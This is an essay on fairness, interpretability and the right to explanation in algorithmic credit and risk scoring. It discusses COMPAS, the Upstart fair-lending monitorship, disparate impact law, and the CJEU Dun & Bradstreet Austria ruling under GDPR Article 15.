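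These results reflect badly on COMPAS, but they are weaker evidence for simple models in general. In ProPublica's data, a model that flagged nobody would have been right about roughly 54% of Black and white defendants. All these methods therefore improve on flagging nobody by about the same modest amount. The rule lists also had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS did.

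The practical difference is that a defendant can read the rules. Eric Loomis, who had twelve previous arrests, would probably have fallen under the third rule. He could have told the judge that the rule treated four minor offences from long ago the same as four violent ones from last year.

### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation starts from the fact that a dataset is finite. Let *L(f)* be the share of cases that a model *f* gets wrong, and let *f*\* be the best model anyone has found. The set of near-equally accurate models, which researchers call the Rashomon set, contains every *f* for which

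*L(f)* ≤ *L(f*\**)* + ε

where ε is a small tolerance such as one percentage point. The data cannot show convincingly which of these models will do best on new people. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains a simple model. This is a reason to look for one, though it doesn't guarantee success. Rudin's main evidence that such sets are often large is that very different algorithms tend to perform about equally well on the same data.

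When many models perform about equally well overall, they can still give different answers about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. Of 1,000 applicants in the FICO competition, a model with 72% accuracy would be wrong about 280 and one with 74% accuracy about 260. The two models would disagree on only 20 people if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and on 540 if the mistakes didn't overlap at all. An applicant whom only one model refuses might reasonably ask why the lender didn't use the other, and some researchers treat such disagreement as a ground for appeal.

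### Newer benchmarks

Both kinds of model have improved since 2018. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC, 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, popular methods that add up many decision trees and are hard to follow, averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. The explainable boosting machine's lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, the published averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by only about 0.001. The paper's own, more compact models trailed the leaders by about 0.01.

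Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of rival, trained in advance on many tables, that make predictions about a new table after reading examples from it. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tests two of them on a health survey. The better one, TabICL, scored 0.8440, and the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430. TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

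The same test shows substantial predictive multiplicity. The foundation models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with those of the explainable boosting machine, compared with about 0.99 for the tree-based models. A hospital that switched to a foundation model would gain almost no overall performance but would rank many patients differently.

Other results are less favourable to interpretable models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.638, a decision tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. On another, XGBoost scored 0.942 and the best interpretable model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, scored 0.878. The comparison did not include an explainable boosting machine, which might have done better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*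 (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets and finds explainable boosting machines among the strongest at predicting quantities. Methods that look for the shortest possible model took much longer to train.

How much accuracy interpretability appears to sacrifice depends heavily on which interpretable model a researcher tests. With a good modern one, the loss on tabular data is usually small and often too small to measure. But an explainable boosting machine with 200 inputs has 200 curves, and few loan officers will study them all. A model short enough to print on a refusal letter may lose a percentage point or two of accuracy.

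Rudin argues that interpretability can also improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. A benchmark cannot show this benefit, because everyone has to use the same data.

The argument is weakest for images and text. Unlike a column in a loan file, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and proposes networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. One such network identifies a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they are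 based on. A user can see which heads the network matched, but not necessarily why it scored them as similar. For text, no existing scorecard can interpret a job application as well as a large language model can.

The evidence supports Rudin's milder law well. Lenders mostly work with data in tables, so reporting the accuracy of an interpretable model would take them little effort and would reveal the exceptions. The stricter law is harder to apply because somebody has to decide whether 72% is "the same level of performance" as 74%, a difficulty that also arises with fairness.

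### How to measure the cost of fairness

Researchers usually train many models on the same data and plot each one as a point, with accuracy on one axis and some measure of disparity on the other. A lender has no reason to choose a model if another is both more accurate and less unequal. The remaining models form the frontier, where a lender can improve on one measure only by doing worse on the other.

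Suppose a lender tests four models on 10,000 past applicants, 2,000 of whom belong to a minority. The approval gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. For simplicity, assume the lender knows whether every applicant would have repaid.

| Model | Accuracy | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 14 points |
| B | 79.7% | 10 points |
| C | 79.2% | 11 points |
| D | 77.0% | 2 points |

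B beats C on both measures, so the frontier consists of A, B and D. Moving from A to D would lower accuracy by 3 points, and moving to B would lower it by 0.3 points. The lender may wonder whether a difference as small as 0.3 points is real.

One way to find out is to calculate how much A's accuracy would vary across other groups of 10,000 applicants. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. A would score between 79.6% and 80.4% about two-thirds of the time. B's 79.7% is within that range, so B seems to be as accurate as A.

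But the lender can compare the models directly, because it tested both on the same applicants. Suppose they disagree about 100 people, and A is right on 65 of them and B on the other 35. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 200 tests, so this is strong evidence that A is slightly better.

Both calculations are correct. The first shows that the loss is small compared with the chance variation in who applies, and the second shows that it is probably not zero.

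### Four programmes where fairness cost almost nothing

The first field evidence was encouraging. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places. Johnson County in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose in California had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect, and El Salvador's education ministry had to choose which 10,000 students to help stay in school. The fourth case used public data on appeals for classroom funding.

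The researchers measured fairness by recall, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches. Before any correction, recall in Johnson County was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers gave each group its own threshold to equalise recall without changing the total number of places. They chose the thresholds using one period's data and tested them on a later period, a stricter test than reusing the same records.

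The disparities shrank considerably, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four cases. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 300 of the 500 people the county selects would otherwise return to jail, and the county moves 20 places near the cut-off from white to Black residents. If ten of the white residents who lose a place and nine of the Black residents who gain one would otherwise return to jail, precision falls from 60% to 59.8%.

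Rodolfa and colleagues suspect the trade-off would be larger in programmes that select a larger share of people, because those near the cut-off would be less likely to have the predicted need and the programme would have to move more places between groups to equalise recall. The trade-off would also be larger if the data predicted much less well for one group. The share selected may help explain why Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a substantial trade-off in Broward County, where they assumed the court would detain 30% of defendants. They also equalised a measure other than recall.

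A lender that approves half its applicants selects a much larger share than Johnson County did. An American lender also cannot copy the method, because a separate threshold for Black applicants would mean using race to decide who gets a loan. It has to look for a different model that applies the same rule to everyone.

### The duty to consider a less discriminatory model

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which includes using race or a close stand-in for it as an input, and disparate impact. A lender can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) sets out the disparate impact test in three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that the model disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender must then show that the model serves a legitimate business need, such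 as predicting default. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

The third step matters because many models can be almost equally accurate. If some of them have a smaller approval gap, a lender that uses one with a large gap is causing harm it could have avoided. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines what a company might say in its defence.

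If a lender could predict repayment perfectly, any reduction in the gap between two groups' approval rates would reduce its accuracy. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 in the first and 700 in the second would repay. The lender would approve exactly those people, leaving a gap of ten percentage points. To close the gap with the fewest errors, it could refuse 100 good customers in the first group or approve 100 bad ones in the second. Either way, it would still be right about 1,900 of the 2,000 applicants, or 95%. Real credit models are much less accurate than this, so this limit does not affect them.

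Laufer and colleagues prove a general version. They measure a model's usefulness to the lender as *U* = TPR − λ × FPR. Here TPR is the share of good customers whom the lender approves, FPR is the share of bad customers whom it approves, and λ is the weight the lender puts on the second. A model with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists whenever the current model's usefulness is no higher than

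*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

In this formula, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each who would repay (with *p*₁ the larger), and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers of good and bad customers. In the example, with λ = 1, refusing good customers lowers usefulness by (1,000/1,500) × 0.1, or about 0.07, and approving bad ones lowers it by (1,000/500) × 0.1, or 0.2. The smaller loss gives *U*\* ≈ 0.93. A model that classified 74% of each type of customer correctly would have a usefulness of 0.48.

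The proof is of limited help to a plaintiff. It shows that a better set of decisions exists, but finding it may require knowing the future. Laufer and colleagues warn against concluding that better models are always available.

The difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model is also a poor excuse for a company if the law only requires it to adopt significant improvements. Laufer and colleagues prove that determining whether any less discriminatory model exists is, in general, computationally intractable. But they also show that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model that is almost the least discriminatory.

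The lender's best defence is that someone suing it can see how its model performed after the lender started using it, and can design an alternative to fit those results. For example, a rule could approve exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old data, plus every new applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap in approval rates between groups of new applicants, but it would be useless. Less absurd models can have the same fault to a lesser degree. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can *reasonably be expected* to do as well on future applicants, though they admit that no formula can settle this.

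They also retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of its own training data, then chose the version with the smallest gap on separate data. On census income data, this reduced the gap by about one percentage point for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and slightly increased its usefulness. For a single decision tree, the gap fell by 4.5 points with no statistically significant loss of usefulness. For logistic regression, it fell by 1.7 points, but usefulness fell too. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the method produced no reliable improvement.

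In the random forest search, the chosen version had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer, so finding such a model in its files is not good evidence of wrongdoing.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The test assumes no such alternative exists until the data show otherwise. This protects companies from claims based on models that look better only by luck, but it makes it hard for a plaintiff with little data to prove that an alternative exists.

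### The search at Upstart

Upstart runs an American online lending platform. Its model uses applicants' education as well as their credit history to help banks and investors decide whom to lend to and at what rate. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let an independent law firm test its model. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, had also required Upstart to research models that discriminate less.

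Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority had the same average as other colleges.

In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax divided the approval rate for each group by the rate for white applicants and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to investigate. If a lender approves 40% of white applicants and 34% of Black applicants, for example, the ratio is 0.85. Upstart's ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, though the exact figure is confidential. No single input appeared to stand in for race, but the method could not rule out that several inputs did so in combination.

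Upstart called the gap an "industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Those inequities may explain much of the gap, but the third step of the legal test would still require asking whether another model could reduce it.

The monitor searched for models that used different combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and different training settings. It judged them by Upstart's measure of error, which covers the risks of both default and early repayment. Lower is better, but the units are secret. Upstart tests a model by dividing its loan records into parts, then leaving out each part in turn, training on the rest and measuring the error on the part left out. The monitor used five such results to calculate a standard error of 10 points for the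 existing model. It decided to recommend a fairer model if that model's average error was no more than 10 points higher than the existing model's and it did not create new problems for other groups.

Two models received the most attention. The table compares them with the existing one.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher, figure confidential | Raised to 0.90 or more |
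| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 2 was within the limit and essentially as good as the existing model at predicting default alone, so there was little reason to fear that using it would push people into debts they couldn't repay. Model 4 reduced the gap more but was outside the limit. It missed more of the people who defaulted, although it classed fewer reliable borrowers as likely to default.

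The monitor, Relman Colfax, also tested whether a difference in error found during development would persist. It trained two models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences may disappear when economic conditions change. The evidence is only suggestive, because Relman Colfax had chosen the fairer model's inputs using data up to 2021, including the loans it then tested the model on.

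Upstart had replaced the model being tested by the time the analysis was complete. The monitor would otherwise probably have recommended Model 2, but instead it advised Upstart to apply the same tests to later versions.

### The dispute over lost accuracy

Upstart accepted nearly all of the recommendations but rejected the 10-point limit. It already compared models by testing both on the same borrowers and checking whether the differences were statistically significant. By this standard, a fairer model had to be at least as accurate as the existing one. In the invented example, model B would pass under the monitor's method but fail under Upstart's.

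Upstart's method is better for testing whether one model is less accurate than another. Some groups of borrowers are harder for both models to predict, so the range of the existing model's results is a poor measure of the difference between them. The monitor's limit also depends on the amount of testing. With the 15 or more results that Upstart normally uses, the limit would have been about 5 points instead of 10, but an extra point of error costs investors the same either way.

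A real loss of accuracy can still be too small to matter. The official commentary on American lending rules refers to needs that a lender can "reasonably" meet by means that create less disparity, and several courts and agencies have described the standard in ways that do not require the alternative to perform identically. Relman Colfax notes that some banks tolerate a 5% drop in a standard measure of accuracy before they rebuild a model. Such a bank could hardly call the same drop unacceptable if accepting it would help Black applicants. Upstart replied that, unlike an ordinary bank, it depends on outside investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

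Upstart's standard is also biased towards the existing model. Its developers tuned that model to do as well as possible on one measure of error, so nearly any alternative will look slightly worse on that measure. Relman Colfax, the monitor, says that in its experience making a model fairer commonly lowers its measured performance, although research suggests that it need not. It warns that if a lender accepts no loss of performance, the search for fairer models may become "window-dressing".

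A monetary limit would make more sense than either statistical rule. The 3.6% fall in expected profit under Model 2 is the most relevant figure in the reports, and a court might well consider it too large. Upstart would have earned more in fees because more people would have accepted loans, but investors would have borne the loss and might have taken their money elsewhere.

The 3.6% is also one of the least reliable figures. The calculation assumes that the existing model's predictions are correct, but on older loans that model and both alternatives predicted too many defaults. Upstart also doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. If many of them would have, a model that approves more applicants could be more profitable than it appears. A lender willing to accept some losses could find out by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, much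 as Amsterdam planned to check a random sample of welfare cases.

The parties were still deadlocked when the monitorship ended in March 2024. Upstart said its own search method could substantially reduce the approval gap, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart had also proposed using applicants' neighbourhoods to target lower interest rates at disadvantaged groups. American law permits such programmes, but the monitor and the two advocacy organisations decided they were not in a position to help design or endorse this one.

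## A refused phone contract in Vienna: the right to an explanation

The monitorship of Upstart's model lasted more than three years, but a refused borrower could not learn from its reports why Upstart had said no. In Austria, a woman identified in the case as CK went to court to get that kind of explanation.

A mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had found that she was not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

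According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in the dispute, the company had given CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more. CK then asked the city of Vienna, the authority responsible, to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that the company had already met its obligations.

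CK went to court again, this time against the city. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The court noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The company seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one behind the refusal. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much CK was entitled to know. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after she had won her earlier case.

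### Articles 15 and 22, and the SCHUFA ruling

The answer depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation whether it is using data about them and get a copy of that data. Under Article 15(1)(h), the organisation must also disclose whether it makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the processing is likely to mean for the person.

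Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Courts still argue about how much a human has to do before a decision stops being solely automated. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) summarises them as requiring explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

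On a narrow reading, these rules would not have covered CK's case. Dun & Bradstreet only calculates the scores, and the phone operator that refuses the contract doesn't know how they are calculated, so each company could have referred her to the other for an explanation.

The CJEU had closed this gap in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A consumer whose credit application had failed because of a SCHUFA score wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Credit agencies therefore have to comply with Article 22 themselves and explain their scores to the people they score.

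Companies must also qualify for one of the three exceptions, which can be hard. In 2025 the Austrian authority dealt with a complaint about an energy supplier that had rejected a customer because of a fully automated rating by the credit agency KSV1870. According to *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, on the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen, the authority let the supplier rely on the contract exception but did not let KSV1870 do so. According to noyb (2025), the campaign group behind the complaint, the authority banned the agency from carrying out such checks without the complainant's consent and ordered both companies to explain their decisions.

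### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, and lawyers had disagreed for years about whether the right existed. The CJEU ruled in CK's case that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation". The court derived this from the right to contest a decision, because a person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively challenge it. Huang and Grote point out that some legal scholars had already argued for this connection.

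Dun & Bradstreet therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The description has to be concise and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because most people could not follow either. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The CJEU added that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

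The words "actually applied" matter here because of the very good rating. If the real assessment differed from the equally weighted one the company had described, it has to explain how the real one reached its result.

The Vienna court's expert had wanted CK to receive considerably more. The table compares the expert's list with the ruling.

| What the expert thought CK needed | What the CJEU decided |
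|---|---|
| The personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex | She is entitled to it and can check that it is correct |
| The mathematical formula | Not enough by itself, and the company does not necessarily have to disclose all of it |
| The value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that get the same value | Not decided item by item, but she must be able to understand how the company used her data |
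| A list of scores from the six months before and after hers, to check that the company had really used this formula | If information the company owes her includes other people's data, an authority or court decides how much she can see |

Suppose the company had written: "We used your age, your address and your payment record. Your payment record is good, but people of your age in your area miss payments more often. At your previous address, you would have passed." This explanation would probably meet the standard. CK could reply that the address was wrong, or that she should not be judged by her neighbours' unpaid bills. Few customers could work out the same information from a formula with 40 coefficients.

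However, she could use the formula to check the company's explanation. She could put in her own data and see whether the result matched her score, which she cannot do with three sentences of plain English. The Vienna court pointed out that the right would be useless if companies could give false explanations undetected, and it had good reason to think that this had already happened to CK. The CJEU requires the explanation to be true but doesn't give her a way to prove that it is false. She would have been better off with both the formula and the plain explanation. The judgment doesn't stop a company from providing both, but a company that considers its formula valuable is unlikely to volunteer it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, a 2025 consumer law blog post on the judgment, notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their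 data.

The Austrian authority interpreted the judgment strictly. Two weeks later, it warned the credit agencies' trade association in a circular that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The answer must address the individual's own case, and an agency that fails to give such an answer can be fined.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law had normally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance, because the interests on both sides have to be weighed in each case. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. Under the GDPR's preamble, the person should still receive some information.

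Eric Loomis would have benefited from this rule, because Northpointe kept the weights in COMPAS secret even from the judges. In the EU, someone with power over the company can now examine what it keeps secret, which makes the company more accountable even if the customer never sees the formula. The customer is still at a disadvantage, because it is hard to argue against a document that only the judge has read. Judges may not understand the document without help, and the one in Vienna needed an expert.

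The CJEU only interprets EU law, so it left the Vienna court to decide CK's case. Separate proceedings, which had begun with a complaint in December 2018, gave an early sign of how Austrian courts would apply the judgment. The agency in that case first denied making automated decisions. The proceedings then revealed that it had given companies a score of 2.02 for the complainant, which meant "very good creditworthiness". PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that on 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation or face enforcement. The court rejected the agency's claim of trade secrecy because the agency had not shown which information was secret and had ignored repeated requests to hand it over.

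The agency had described its method in general terms, which are summarised in an earlier order in the same case, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024). The agency said it used data on payment problems, debt collection and insolvency, as well as on age and occupation. It gave the most weight to income, payment behaviour and line of work, and assumed that young people were more likely to default. This description is useful, since a young applicant might well want to dispute the use of age, but it doesn't explain why this particular person scored 2.02 and not 1.5 or 3.

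In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) limited who is entitled to an explanation. The case concerned a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain the score because companies *could* base decisions on it. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that order because the lower court had not established that any company had actually based a decision about the man on the score. The right to meaningful information applies only if an automated decision had legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

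This follows the wording of Article 15(1)(h) closely, but it makes the right less useful. Somebody who wants to understand a score before applying for a mortgage has to be turned down first. A customer who is offered only payment in advance may not know that a score was the reason, and the companies hold the records that would prove it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's newer AI Act covers some of the cases that the GDPR leaves out. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Affected people who believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope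 notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so an operator could not avoid it by having an employee make the final choice. The duty also falls on the organisation that uses the system, so CK could have asked the operator, which knows what score it requires. Dun & Bradstreet may not know this. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must be good enough for consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

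In its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) told consumers that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the AI Act in July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amendments postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, including those used in lending, to 2 December 2027, while the Act in general still applied from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it appears to have been in force since August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that it therefore owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

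### Why anyone is owed an explanation

These laws assume that people should get an explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) offers the most influential argument for this, based on what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People have a strong interest in being able to look after themselves when institutions make decisions that shape their lives. According to Huang and Grote, Vredenburgh regards the ability to contest a decision as central to this. People need explanations both to contest decisions and to find their way around an institution's rules in pursuit of their goals.

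CK, for example, couldn't tell without a reason whether the agency had confused her with someone else, whether another operator would refuse her too, or whether she could do anything about it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), whom Huang and Grote also discuss, add that people can plan their lives only if society is reasonably regular and understandable and its mistakes can be corrected. None of this depends on how accurate the score is. If an agency is right about 99% of customers but won't explain its scores, the other 1% are just as helpless, and the 99% still don't know what would change their scores.

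A common objection is that people don't demand this of human institutions. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suggest that this may be a double standard. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) and Taylor (2024) conclude that the right needs radical revision or should be abandoned, because it requires more transparency than service industries, governments or even scientists normally provide. Holding software to a higher standard could also make institutions worse. If explanations are expensive, a phone company might leave its decisions to sales staff who can refuse customers on a hunch.

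The GDPR does apply a double standard. If a shop assistant had judged from CK's appearance that she wouldn't pay her bills, Article 15(1)(h) would not have entitled her to an explanation. But this may be a reason to require explanations from people too. Vredenburgh's argument applies to any institution with enough power over people, whether or not it uses software, and some human institutions already have to give reasons. Judges write judgments, and American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons even if a loan officer made the decision.

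There are also good reasons to treat a credit agency differently from a shop assistant. A customer can argue with the assistant on the spot or try another shop, but a bad credit score affects the customer at every company that buys scores from the same agency. Software is also much easier to explain than a person in one respect. An agency can change one fact about CK, rerun the calculation and see how the result changes, which is impossible with a shop assistant's decision. Huang and Grote make the related point that counterfactual explanations take little effort to generate and don't require anyone to examine the model's internal workings. The double-standard objection is therefore strong against a right to full disclosure of every model, but fairly weak against what the CJEU requires.

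Taylor also argues that explanations of algorithms may overlook the context of a decision or fail to identify what made the difference. Dun & Bradstreet's first explanation was an extreme case, since a calculation that rated CK as very good could hardly explain why she was refused. Huang and Grote reply that, under certain conditions, counterfactual explanations identify what made the difference. If CK would have passed at another address with everything else unchanged, the address made a difference.

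This answers only part of the objection. Such an explanation varies the facts about the applicant but holds the institution's choices fixed. If the operator had raised its minimum score the week before CK applied, the statement about her address would still be true, but the new minimum would better explain why she was refused and the previous month's customers were not. Amsterdam's welfare applicants were in a similar position, because the low threshold caused many of the wrong flags. An explanation should therefore include the threshold and who chose it. Requiring both companies to explain themselves, as the Austrian authority did in the KSV1870 case, makes this more likely.

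Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that ordinary people can use the explanations. Interpreting one correctly takes some knowledge of statistics and of the field, and most applicants have neither. Huang and Grote respond that counterfactual explanations are much easier to understand than statistical summaries, because children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how past events might have gone differently. That is true, but an applicant can understand "You would have passed at your previous address" without knowing whether it gives them grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote are themselves pessimistic about how often such an explanation would provide those grounds.

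CK's case suggests a simpler reply, that applicants don't have to do this alone. She had a lawyer, the court had an expert, and noyb supported the customer in the KSV1870 case. An explanation that means little to an applicant may be enough for an adviser who has seen many others. Relying on advisers makes the right less equal in practice, since someone refused a €10 phone contract may not be able to afford a lawyer. But people can spot some mistakes without expertise, such as a very good credit rating given as the reason for refusing a contract.

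Other philosophers accept the right but doubt that self-advocacy is enough to justify it. Lazar (2024) focuses on whether institutions, especially public ones, exercise their power legitimately. On this view, a welfare agency that uses an opaque model owes the public an account of its rules even if no individual claimant could use the account, because citizens are entitled to judge how officials use power over them. This avoids Grote and Paulo's objection, since journalists and opposition politicians can read the account on everyone's behalf. It is less clear that a phone company owes the public anything similar, so CK's claim probably still rests on her own need to know.

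## What a refused applicant can prove: a proposal for contestable decisions

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation because she could not contest a refusal she did not understand. But an applicant can understand a refusal and still be unable to show that it was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what a refused applicant would have to show before a company should, by its own standards, reverse its decision.

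One of their examples comes from German Credit, a widely used set of 1,000 old loan records. They trained a decision tree on it and found an applicant whom the tree refused a loan of 1,344 marks. The tree would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for 1,382 marks and nothing else had changed. We will call the applicant Vera. Her name and the rest of her story are invented, but the two amounts come from the data.

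The tree is a bad model. It has 16 levels and classified about 68% of the people in the test set correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for about 70%. Freiesleben and colleagues also picked the refusal that the smallest change would reverse. A better model would produce fewer oddities like this, but it would still make mistakes, and the people it refused would still have to find out whether their refusals were mistakes.

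### Justification, recourse and contestability

Vera might doubt that the bank should use this tree on anybody. Huang and Grote call this a question of justification. The developers and the bank are responsible for answering it, and the answer depends on how the model performs across all applicants.

Or Vera might accept the refusal and want to know how to get a loan next time. This is recourse, the purpose of most research on counterfactual explanations. According to the counterfactual, she would get the loan if she applied for 38 marks more. This is bad advice, because borrowing slightly more does not make her any likelier to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues expect recourse to change the facts as well as the decision, so that the applicant gets the loan and then repays it.

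If Vera thinks the refusal was a mistake, she needs contestability. Huang and Grote define this as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked, which for them includes reviewing, correcting or rerunning it. Research on recourse usually assumes that the bank and the applicant are cooperating. Contestability sets them against each other, since a bank that helps Vera find its mistake may face a legal claim. She also needs different facts. "You would have passed if you were three years younger" is useless for planning her next application, but it could be just what she needs for an age discrimination complaint.

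Huang and Grote describe two standards for how strong the information has to be. It must show a serious possibility of error under a triggering standard, so that the bank has to look again, and be enough to reverse the decision under an overturn standard. Their own definition requires only the triggering standard, while Freiesleben and colleagues seek evidence that justifies a reversal.

Other researchers define contestability by procedure. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) describes a contestable system as one open to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design. Borrowers might help choose the inputs, for example. After a refusal, Vera should be able to exchange arguments with someone who can change the decision, explain how the model reached it, and say why the bank considers it a good one.

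Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions from organisations and individuals responding to the Australian government's 2019 proposal to make contestability a principle of AI ethics. Most respondents treated contesting an algorithm's decision much like contesting a person's, through internal complaints, ombudsmen and courts. The applicant would learn of the decision, receive an explanation, ask for a review and get a new decision. National Australia Bank wanted the same accountability rules for human and automated decisions, but warned that a human who remakes a decision can introduce bias.

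Vera needs information to prove the bank's mistake and a procedure that gives her someone to prove it to. Without the information, she would have nothing to say even to a sympathetic loan officer. The information-based definition is more useful for deciding what the bank should disclose.

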